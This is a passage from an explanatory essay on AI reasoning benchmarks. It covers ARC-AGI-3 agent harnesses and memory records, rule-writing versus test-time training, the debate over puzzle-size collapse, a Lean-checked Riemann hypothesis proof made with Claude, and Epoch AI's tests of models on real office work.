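It is also unclear how well a score on the public games predicts a score on the hidden games. ARC Prize said at launch that it had made the hidden games harder, and Sol's results are consistent with that. But in its testing policy, ARC Prize now describes the public games as the harder set and expects higher scores on the semi-private games.

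Schema fits the second reading much better than the provider adapter does. People decided that the model should identify objects, write a simulator, test the simulator against the record and search inside it, and they built tools for each stage. Fox and colleagues count twelve custom tools, which replace the usual ones. But nobody told the model what the objects in a particular game were or how they behaved, so it still had to do the work that Pfister and Jud consider hardest.

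*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes one of Schema's predecessors, a harness from May that also had a model write a simulator, check it against past observations and plan with it. Rodionov prompted the model to simplify its programs too, on the principle that a simpler rule is more likely to be the real one. Rodionov used the same prompts and code for every game, and they contained nothing specific to any of them. But Fox and colleagues put the prompt at about 600 lines, nearly all of it about how to model a game of this kind, so the harness still contained a lot of advice about the benchmark.

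The start-up Symbolica built a harness in which one agent directed four others, called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver, which shared a database of findings. With this harness, Opus 4.6 scored 36.1% on ARC-AGI-3 soon after the benchmark launched, or 39.0% by the current formula. A commenter in the forum discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* objected to the "super specific prompt" and to the use of public games, which ARC Prize meant for development.

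### A complete record, searched with code

Fox and colleagues won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition for a harness designed to add memory without adding a procedure. They started with a standard coding agent, a model that can read and write files and run programs, and added a single file called PRO-LONG. The harness records every move in this file, along with the model's stated plan and the resulting screen, without summarising or deleting anything.

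The file can reach 320,000 lines, far more than a model can usefully read at once, so the model searches it with code. It might look up every move after which the score rose, or check whether a certain switch has ever opened a certain door. Writing a summary requires guessing what will matter later. With a complete record, the model can go back for a detail that seemed unimportant 200 moves ago.

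Fox and colleagues compared this agent with the same agent without the file, on all 25 public games with a limit of 500 moves. The file added 18.0 points on average across three models. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%, averaged over five runs. They then took away some of GPT-5.5's tools but left it the file:

| Tools for using the record | Score |
|---|---|
| Reading only | 23.1% |
| Reading and text search | 27.2% |
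| Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| All of these, plus writing and editing files | 41.2% |

A model that could only read the record did about as well as one that had every tool but no record. Neither the record nor the code helped much without the other. Notes added very little once the agent had the record. Wiping its other files before every request lowered its score by only half a point, while removing the record lowered it by four.

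PRO-LONG doesn't strictly pass Chollet's test, because its prompt of about 30 lines contains some knowledge of the format. The prompt includes the facts that a rise in score means a cleared level and that most games limit moves, along with advice to look for connected shapes that might be players, walls or goals. This help may partly explain why GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% even without the record, when it had scored under 1% on the semi-private games with the standard harness. But it can't explain the further 17 points gained with the record, because the comparison agent received nearly all of the same help.

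Fox and colleagues also tested whether the method is general by trying it on NetHack, an old dungeon game in which death is permanent and a run can take over 10,000 moves. Each agent played five times in a row and was scored on its best attempt, by the chance that a person who had got that far would go on to win. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5% with the record and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3 averaged 11.3% and 5.1%. The gap was small on the first attempt and grew with later ones, as one would expect if the agent was learning from its deaths. But all five attempts used the same dungeon, so some of the learning may have been remembering the map.

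With the stronger Fable 5 and a limit of 2,000 moves, PRO-LONG scored 94.6% on the public games in a single run for $1,500. Repeating some games and keeping the better results raised the score to 97.4% and the total cost to $1,750. That is within two points of Schema's score, at less than a third of the cost and with no instructions to build a simulator.

### Dividing the credit

When the parts of a system depend on each other, subtracting a model's score without a harness from its score with one does not show how much credit the harness's builders deserve. In the PRO-LONG experiment, the value of the record depended on whether the model could run code, and Astra's gain from extra thinking depended on whether it could remember. It is more informative to ask what each part contributed to an unfamiliar game, and what happens when another model uses the same harness.

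If harnesses did the adapting, their benefits should depend much less on the model and the game than they do. With PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% when Fox and colleagues kept the best of five attempts at each game, while Fable 5 scored 82.1% with the best of only two. Both had the same record and the same limit of 500 moves. *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a general agent that led in May 2026 with a score of just 5.2%, despite having memory and code tools. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a harness from Duke University, where Fox works, raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

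The games in which PRO-LONG helped most also suggest that its record helps by working as memory. In some games, the current screen shows nearly everything the player needs to know, and agents did well with or without the record. The record mattered in games where the past affects the present. In one of these, g50t, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to time several ghosts so that they hold switches open.

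The game m0r0 is harder to classify. The player controls two blocks at once in something like a maze. With the record available, GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator without being told to, added switches to it as later levels introduced them, and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the record. The model essentially produced Schema's procedure itself. Astra similarly writes out a game's rules in its own notation. Schema's instructions may spell out something these models can already do when they have the memory and tools.

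That weakens the second reading of Schema's score but doesn't rule it out. Schema prompts the model to build a simulator in every game, and Fox and colleagues don't report how often their agent built one unprompted. Sol scored 38.3% with memory alone and 95.35% with Schema. Schema also gave Sol code, more moves and second attempts, so we can't attribute all 57 points to the procedure. It probably helped Sol a good deal, though, whereas Astra, two months later, needed only the memory.

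Other harnesses combine memory with method. Frieder describes an agent that tests ideas in short bursts of moves and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. Using an open model on a single graphics card, it scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. The files are general memory, but people supplied a small piece of scientific method by deciding that the agent should keep a list of rejected ideas. When NVIDIA tested its general-purpose agent, AVO, it deliberately left out any layer for modelling ARC games but borrowed parts of the agent's interface from another team's harness for these games.

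Training can also move a procedure from the software into the model. Frieder's system recorded its agents' full working so that developers could train the model on it, and one of the competition entries used weights produced by reinforcement learning. If a company trains a model on enough successful runs from a harness like Schema, the model will learn to write simulators and test them without being told to. It would then score well using only its own memory, and the people who designed the procedure would still deserve some of the credit.

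## Is writing down explicit rules a substitute for adapting, or a way to do it?

When GPT-6 Astra played the games of ARC-AGI-3, it recorded their rules and the state of the board in its own shorthand. ARC Prize calls this a key behaviour and says Astra turned unfamiliar games into "compact symbolic world models". Such a model predicts what each action will do, using explicit statements such as "this key turns the bucket" rather than patterns in a network's weights. Someone who thinks AI systems succeed only within explicit frameworks of rules could count Astra's notes as one more framework, but Astra wrote this one itself while playing, whereas the Schema harness instructed its models to write a simulator.

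### What Astra wrote

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) reproduces one of ARC Prize's examples. On the eighth level of a game called s5i5, Astra's notes begin "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". "L8" is the level, "hub q2" gives the orientation of a hub, and the lengths belong to the game's mechanisms. The numbers 8 and 14 are probably colours, since the games use 16 colours. If so, "14=1" means that the part in colour 14 is one unit long. Astra also noted which control performs each operation.

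Such notes help a player plan and catch mistakes. Suppose a game has a hub that can point in four directions and three arms, each between one and five cells long. The game then has only 4 × 5³ = 500 possible states, and the player can record any of them with four numbers instead of the screen's 4,096 cells. If the player has also written down that clicking a grey square lengthens the first arm by one cell, it can try out a plan by changing one number at a time. It can also find errors in its rules, because a wrong rule will eventually give a length that doesn't match the screen.

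ARC Prize found that earlier models often saw what a single action did but didn't put together an account of the rules. Astra scored much higher when the harness preserved its private reasoning as well as its notes, so the notes still left a lot out.

### Three readings of the shorthand

For Chollet, adapting to something new means combining known parts into a new program. Turning, lengthening and clicking are familiar operations, and the rules of s5i5 are a new combination of them. On this view, writing the rules is the adaptation itself. ARC Prize, whose post Chollet reviewed before publication, says that the benchmark required AI to build causal world models efficiently and that "Astra clears this bar," but that this is not proof of AGI.

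Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. He also wrote that nobody knows how robust this ability is, which he called the key question. He published on the day ARC Prize released its results and called his comments very tentative, partly because OpenAI had revealed so little about how the system works. That lack of detail also makes his claim of vindication hard to assess. A neural network trained on text and code can write logical rules without built-in symbolic machinery, so the symbols in a model's notes don't show what kind of machinery produced them.

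A critic can object that a system which adapts by writing rules will learn only what rules can express. People learn a great deal that they can't put into words, such as how hard to press a brake pedal or how to recognise a friend's voice on the phone. ARC-AGI-3 can't reveal this weakness because its designers wrote every game as a computer program, which means an exact set of rules always exists. ARC Prize says the games are deterministic and have closed-ended mechanics and goals.

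The objection limits how far anyone can generalise from Astra's score, but it doesn't show that Astra failed to adapt to the games. A system can have only one way of adapting and still adapt very well. To show that rule-writing is a substitute for adapting, a critic would need a case where the written rules stay the same when the situation changes, or where another kind of learner copes and the rule-writer does not.

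### Adapting by changing the weights

Test-time training is another kind of learning, and it produces no stated rule at all. The system adjusts a model's weights to each puzzle, roughly as follows:

1. The system takes the puzzle's example pairs and makes variants of them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. Rotations and reflections alone can turn three pairs into 24.
2. It trains the model briefly on these pairs, which gives it a version of the model specialised for this puzzle.
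3. The specialised model receives the test input and writes the output grid directly.
4. The system goes back to the original weights before it starts the next puzzle.

Test-time training was behind many of the best results of 2024. In their report on that year's competition, Chollet and colleagues credit the MindsAI team with pioneering it on ARC. MindsAI raised its score on the secret ARC-AGI-1 tasks from 33% to 55.5% within a year. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used test-time training with an 8-billion-parameter model and scored 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. Chollet and colleagues say that no system that predicted grids directly with fixed weights had passed 11%. Their own leaderboard lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks, but both figures are far below the scores achieved with test-time training.

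So a system can adapt to a new puzzle without writing anything down. Chollet and colleagues fit this into the same theory by treating both program search and test-time training as recombination. Program search makes long combinations of a few general operations, while test-time training makes shallow combinations of the vast number of specialised functions already in a model's weights. On their account, writing rules is one of several ways to adapt.

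To prepare their models for test-time training, successful teams relied on large collections of ARC-like puzzles, one of which had 400,000. People need far fewer puzzles, so a critic of explicit rules can't present test-time training as the natural, human-like alternative.

Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way language models handle tasks outside their training, and to become popular from 2026. It helped NVARC win the 2025 competition, but the commercial models that later overtook NVARC did not use it. Vakde and others have continued to develop the method in small networks, aiming to learn from as few puzzles as possible.

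### Puzzles that suit programs and puzzles that don't

A system uses induction when it finds a program that fits the examples and runs it, and transduction when it predicts the output grid directly. Chollet and colleagues report that as soon as transduction began to work in late 2023, researchers noticed that the two methods solved quite different sets of tasks. Li and colleagues studied the difference in detail and won first prize for best paper in the 2024 competition.

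If the rule is to draw as many squares as there are red cells, a program will count correctly every time, but a network that writes the grid directly may be off by one. A network may easily solve a task that depends on which cells look like part of the same damaged shape, while a programmer struggles to define "damaged", as Simon Ouellette did with "object".

The difference may have persisted on ARC-AGI-2. When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's neural network, the combination scored 7.5 points more than NVARC alone. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC also solved, adding it would have gained nothing. Case and Danger conclude that the combination is better than either part, but the two scores may come from different secret puzzle sets, which could account for part of the gap.

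This is the critic's best evidence from the static puzzles, because it suggests that a system that could only write programs would miss some puzzles that a different kind of learner can solve. It applies less well to reasoning models, which can state a rule in English and then apply it with the same network. An ordinary computer can't follow a rule such as "repair the damaged part of the pattern", but a model can, because its network supplies much of the knowledge that the rule leaves out, including what "damaged" means.

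### Agents that learn only through text

Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-3, which uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, is a useful case because it stores everything it learns about a game while playing as text or code. Frieder explains that the system trains no weights on the test games and has no separate network trained to explore. Its files of rules, rejected ideas and scripts remain available when the conversation becomes too long for the model to read. The system scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard, so text and code can evidently hold most of what a player needs to learn in these games.

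Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (*Guessing Without Momentum*, 2026) entered the same competition with the same open model and the same limits of one graphics card and nine hours, and their best run scored 34.38. The comparison doesn't isolate the value of Frieder's files, because the two systems differed in many ways and Frieder also submitted a version whose weights had been trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices and says no single component explains them.

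Aioanei and colleagues found signs that keeping rules matters. They gave AI agents the games' source code and had them examine 109 failed plays. In six, the main problem was that the model had learned a rule and then lost it when the harness cut the conversation. A wrong theory of the level was the main problem in 38.

A written rule can make a mistake look settled, even when the evidence against it is in the same conversation. One failure in the game ls20 came from a rule that the model had written as code. A bar on the screen shrinks as the player moves, and the model printed 17 measurements of it. Eight suggested that each move removes four cells, but three contradicted this. The model still wrote the four-cell rule into its route planner, which predicted that a 45-move route would leave eight cells of the bar. The game ended on move 22.

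The model usually had a rule but didn't always test it. In a closer reading of 50 failed plays, the AI readers found a stated rule in every one. They judged that in 11 plays the model had properly tested the rule before relying on it, in 25 it had partly tested it, and in 14 it had not tested it at all. These counts are rough, because a second reading of 32 of the plays found proper tests in 21, whereas the original reading had found them in only 8.

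An obvious remedy is to train the model to check its rules. Aioanei and colleagues retrained it on 736 rewritten replies that all included checks, then had the original and retrained models play 30 new games.

| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that state a rule in code | 68 | 678 |
| Share of those that test it against the record | 18% | 82% |
| Typical length of a reply | 378 tokens | 1,370 tokens |
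| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |

The retrained model wrote ten times as many rules, tested most of them, and played much worse in the same time. Every training example contained a check, so the model couldn't learn when a check is worth making. Its replies also changed in other ways, and Aioanei and colleagues don't claim that the checking caused the decline. The result still counts against the idea that a system adapts better simply by writing and verifying more rules. A check helps only if it can distinguish between theories the player is seriously considering and its result affects what the player does next.

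### Do people form and test theories too?

If people learn new games without anything like explicit rules, Astra's method would seem unlike human intelligence. People do seem to have rules in mind when they solve static puzzles. In the ConceptARC study, most people who solved a puzzle could state the intended rule, though they may have put it into words only afterwards, because the study asked them to.

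Games provide different evidence because players can test a theory with a move that doesn't directly help them win. In the game ls20, the player walks to a goal that opens only when a figure called the key matches it in shape, colour and orientation. Stepping on certain tiles changes the key. Aioanei and colleagues followed one person who stepped on a tile, saw the key turn to match the goal, and paused for 3.6 seconds. The player could then have walked to the goal, but instead stepped on the tile again, which undid the match and showed what the tile does.

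A model in the same position took the simpler route. It treated the tile as collected, like a coin in an ordinary video game, and moved to the goal. The goal opened, but it would have done so under either theory, so the result didn't show which one was right. Several replies later, the model identified the tile as still there and corrected its mistake.

The person's detour was common. Aioanei and colleagues collected 18 recordings of people who completed the game. In 17 of them, the player paused longer than usual after the key first turned, and in 9 the player turned it again before entering the goal. People typically paused for 0.96 seconds after an action that changed the key and 0.46 seconds after other actions. The researchers suggest players use these pauses to discard theories that no longer fit. They call the habit of returning to an unexplained event "momentum", and think it may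 come from a drive to understand.

They also say that the recordings don't establish motive, and that a player might step on a tile twice out of playfulness or by mistake. Another comparison in the same paper is less favourable to the theory. In five of six recordings of people who finished the whole game, the player turned the key exactly once on the first level, which is all the level requires. In three of the four model plays, the model turned it at least five times. In two of them, the model thought it had finished the level when the key matched the goal, so extra turns are not reliable evidence of curiosity.

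How people played the third level, which introduces a tile that changes the key's colour, is more telling. The model identified the new tile at the start of all four of its plays, but in three of them it didn't use that knowledge. It walked to the goal with a key of the wrong colour and lost a life. In all seven human recordings, the player stepped on the colour tile before the one that turns the key, so people had apparently understood that the colour tile mattered, whether or not they could have said why.

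So people appear to do something like forming and testing theories, which makes it hard to dismiss the same procedure in a machine as fake adaptation. But we can't tell from the recordings whether human theories consist of explicit statements. A player may sense that the tile matters long before forming an idea as definite as Astra's notes.

### What happens to the rules when the game changes

A player that has adapted should change its rules when they stop working. Each new level of an ARC-AGI-3 game tests this to some extent, because it can bring new objects, a new layout and a new way to win. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examined what an agent did with its written knowledge at 689 level changes. The agent used PRO-LONG's complete record of moves and kept everything else it learned in scripts and notes that it wrote itself, so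 each rule could be traced from file to file.

The comparison covered seven runs with three underlying models. In the best run, Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 99.95%. The prompt for that run described only the interface and gave no hint that there was a character to control or a goal to reach.

The agent hardly ever kept using its old scripts, which suggests that it was not building a fixed framework and applying it. Of 2,319 scripts it had written before a change of level, it abandoned 74% and rewrote 23%. When one script called another, both belonged to the same level in 597 of 630 cases.

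The agent kept the general rules by writing them out again. In the game su15, its simulator for the fifth level had nine functions. For the sixth level, it kept the five that described how the game works and replaced the four that described the player's disc, the other pieces, the units chasing the disc, and the way to win. Wu and colleagues see rewriting as the point where the agent must separate the laws of the game from the facts of one level. This is strong evidence that rule-writing can be a way to adapt, because the written rules changed with the situation and the agent decided which parts to keep.

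In the same study, an earlier agent cleared the first level of the game wa30 with a theory about boxes it could push, then failed the second by relying on the same theory. The worst mistakes came from specific numbers that were correct on one level and wrong on the next. The agent fixed this by replacing them with parameters that it had to set again for each level. In the game sp80, for instance, a script that fixes the board at 19 by 19 cells stops working when the board changes size, but one that takes the size as a parameter can keep working.

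The agent added claims to its plain-text notes but never removed any, so contradictions accumulated and it had to go back to the record of moves to settle them. When a rule is written as code, the agent can instead run it on past moves to see whether it fails.

A harder test would reverse a rule in the middle of a level, for instance by swapping the left and right keys after move 80. The new rule contradicts the first 80 moves, so an agent that insists on a rule that fits every past move would have to reject it or realise that the game had changed. A person would probably notice the swap within a few key presses, and an agent that did as well would have shown that it can revise its assumptions about what kind of rule to look for.

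Systems without stated rules could run into a similar problem. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) studies neural networks that learn a small grid world from a few records of what actions did there, with no written rules. It reports that records made under the right rule helped even when they came from a different layout. Records made under a wrong rule made the network perform worse than it did with no records, even when the layout was the same. The networks had therefore learned to use the effects of actions rather than the look of the scene, which is a real form of adaptation. But after a rule change, the old records would be ones made under the wrong rule, and the network would need a way to stop using them.

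### Transfer, and rules that are hard to state

*Continual-ARC* (2026) tested whether a library of written rules also helps with new tasks. It gave the model Kimi K3.1 Pro a stream of ARC-AGI-2 tasks and let it store programs in a library. When old tasks came back, the library cut the model's spending by 92% compared with starting afresh, and the model solved 99% of them on 3% of its budget. The library saved nothing on tasks the model had never seen. Lighter methods of storing experience also saved nothing on unseen ARC-AGI-3 games.

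In Pfister and Jud's terms, each stored program is a skill, and the library gave the model more skills without making it better at creating them. The result may reflect the benchmark as much as the model, because ARC's designers deliberately gave every task a different rule, which left little to reuse. A fairer test of transfer would use families of games that look different but share a mechanism, and measure whether a player needs fewer moves to discover that mechanism the second time.

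Rules that can't be described briefly would be the hardest test for a system like Astra. For example, a creature in a game might let the player pass or not depending on dozens of weak cues in its colour, shape and movement, with some randomness added. After a few hundred encounters, a person might guess correctly most of the time without being able to explain how. A player that relied on notes such as "14=1" would have nothing exact to write down. Randomness alone might not stop such a player, since AlexNot has recovered differential equations from sparse and noisy data, but those equations are short.

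Even this test might not separate the two kinds of learning cleanly. An agent that can run code could save all its encounters in a file and write a program that fits a small statistical model to them. The program would be explicit, but its most important contents would be learned numbers that nobody can read as rules.

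## Do the gains carry over to work that cannot be checked in advance?

In grid puzzles and games, a model can easily check an attempt against the puzzle's examples or the game's next screen. Pfister and Jud think most real problems offer no such check. Their argument implies that if reasoning models succeed mainly by trying things and discarding the failures, they should do best where checks are easy and reliable, and much worse where a person has to judge the finished work.

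A model can use easy checks while it answers, as Greenblatt's program-writing system did. Developers can also use them in training, since reinforcement learning needs some way to score each attempt. Either use would make models better at work that is easy to check, so better results on such work would not by themselves show that models search when they answer.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A much-discussed early test came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

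- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a line.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

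A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole solution wrong.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning models pulled ahead on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size, around seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, both kinds scored near zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

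In these tests, only the graders had the simulator. The models had to keep track of the disks in their written working, using the same network that made the mistakes. Their failures therefore may not count against the prediction, even though anyone can check a move against the rules in a second.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three, yet the graders marked the models wrong for not solving these puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the moves, they solved the 15-disk puzzle with very high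 accuracy in under 5,000 tokens.

Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from a revised version, but they stood by their conclusion. Eight disks take 255 moves, which fits easily within the limit. With ten disks, the models typically made their first mistake within about 100 of the 1,023 moves, long before they could have run out of space. The models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen's program test doesn't refute these points, because Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise and a model can write the program from memory.

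Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. It did far better on River Crossing than the models in Apple's study. It solved the crossings with a two-person boat and got 100 pairs across with a four-person boat.

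The 100-pair crossing is less impressive than it sounds because a simple routine solves it. With a four-seat boat, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings. Gemini could repeat a good pattern for that long, but it struggled most with a much shorter problem, four or five pairs and a three-seat boat, where no such routine works and the solver has to search and back out of dead ends.

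### A steady rate of small mistakes

Tower of Hanoi tests whether a solver can follow a simple procedure without making a mistake. It hardly tests search, because the procedure determines every move. If each move is independently correct with probability $p$, a solution of $L$ moves is entirely correct with probability $p^L$, and each extra disk roughly doubles $L$.

| Disks | Moves | Perfect solutions at 99% per move | Perfect solutions at 99.9% per move |
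|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | under 0.01% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically none | 2% |

A solver that makes one mistake in a hundred moves at every puzzle size will therefore appear to collapse between five and eight disks. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle with shuffled labels, so they could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy collapsed as before, and the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors.

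A constant error rate doesn't explain all of Apple's results. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and a three-pair River Crossing puzzle is too short for rare errors to explain failures on it.

Later models failed in a similar way. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy often fell by more than 50% past a certain size. They had expected a genuine reasoner to get worse gradually and one that relied on shallow patterns to collapse suddenly. The table shows why that test can't separate the two, and their own paper notes that the formula for Tower of Hanoi, $p^L$, produces a sharp collapse.

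If slips are the problem, a system can correct them. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without one mistake. They used a separate request for every move and drew samples until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If each sample is right with probability $p$ and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

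$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If each sample is right 99% of the time and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the vote picks a wrong move about once in 96 million moves, so a run of a million moves has a 99% chance of being perfect. Fairly small models that don't reason at length were good enough.

Voting replaced the verifier here, so a long task doesn't always need an outside check. But Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into single steps in advance, and they say that finding such a division automatically is an open problem. Their result supports the sceptics' view that people supply the framework, but it also shows that a collapse at eight disks is weak evidence of what a model understands.

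### The Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence that the gains extend beyond puzzles comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

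No developer could have trained Claude on the solution, because nobody had one, but the solution does use known mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. In Chollet's terms, the proof is a new combination of known parts by a system with enormous priors. It is therefore strong evidence that the system can build something new, but weak evidence that it learns efficiently.

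Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checking program accepted it. According to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), the Lean community announced that it had "full confidence" in the proof. Five days after the release, a group at Anthropic working with Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed checking.

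### What the proof checker supplied

Lean is about as good a verifier as exists. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, add them to get $2m + 2n$, and rewrite that as $2(m+n)$. Lean checks whether each line follows from the last and rejects the proof if one doesn't. It doesn't suggest writing the numbers as $2m$ and $2n$, and it accepts any number of true statements that don't help prove the result.

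This limits how much of the Riemann proof a search with quick checks can explain. Lean can detect a wrong step at once, but it can't predict that a strategy will fail after another 100,000 lines. Someone had to judge which ideas were worth pursuing before that judgement could be tested, and Pfister and Jud say search can't handle this kind of problem.

Some of that judgement came from Alpöge. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine comparison between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's description of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". OpenAI's results are better evidence of what a model can do when a person only chooses the question, because the Riemann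 proof came from a mathematician and a model working together.

People also supplied the statement to be proved. A proof checker can't verify that a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so a person has to read it and decide. In this case, Lean's shared mathematical library already contained a statement of the hypothesis.

In an earlier case, Claude made progress before any formal check. In August, it failed to prove the hypothesis when asked, but it found a better bound on a related question about the zeta function's zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic describes this as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude wrote up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist validate them. The Lean version followed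 while two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, so Lean confirmed the result but doesn't seem to have guided Claude to it.

The checker mattered most for getting others to accept the Riemann proof. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which no referee could read. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the argument still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. If Claude had produced an equally long argument in a field without proof checkers, nobody could have told whether it was right.

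### Epoch AI's own work

Most office work has no automatic checker like Lean. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on jobs its own staff do regularly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for these benchmarks. Epoch instead chose tasks that require a model to gather context and use tools, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, in October, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with average scores of 65%.

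*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models, including two newer ones. Epoch's graders marked the work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

The models' shortcomings fit the prediction well. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. When a model drafts an article, it has no equivalent of running a program and seeing the wrong grid, so it will stop if it rates its draft too highly. Chollet had suspected a similar weakness in how o3 judged its plans.

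Success at checkable work also didn't carry over automatically. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record on Epoch's index of mathematics benchmarks but only tied with Fable 5.1 on the staff tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tied on Epoch's general benchmark index but were 17 points apart at real work.

The same scores also count against the prediction. If the October and November averages are comparable, the best result on work that can't be checked easily rose by 17 points in about a month. The models may also have fallen short for reasons other than missing feedback, because the tasks required visual design and knowledge of how Epoch works. Epoch's standard is also high, and many competent outsiders might not meet it on their first attempt.

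### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The problem with Epoch's tasks may be that they are difficult as well as hard to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools.

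The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would be right on a single try, at least once in four tries, and on all four tries at each of the four questions in a family.

| Model | One try | At least once in four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% |
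| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires a correct answer 16 times in a row. Any solver's score falls under that requirement. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread evenly across questions, it would score only about 70% on this measure. It scored higher because its mistakes fall on the same few questions every time. For the same reason, three extra tries raised its score by only a tenth of a point, so drawing more samples would barely help.

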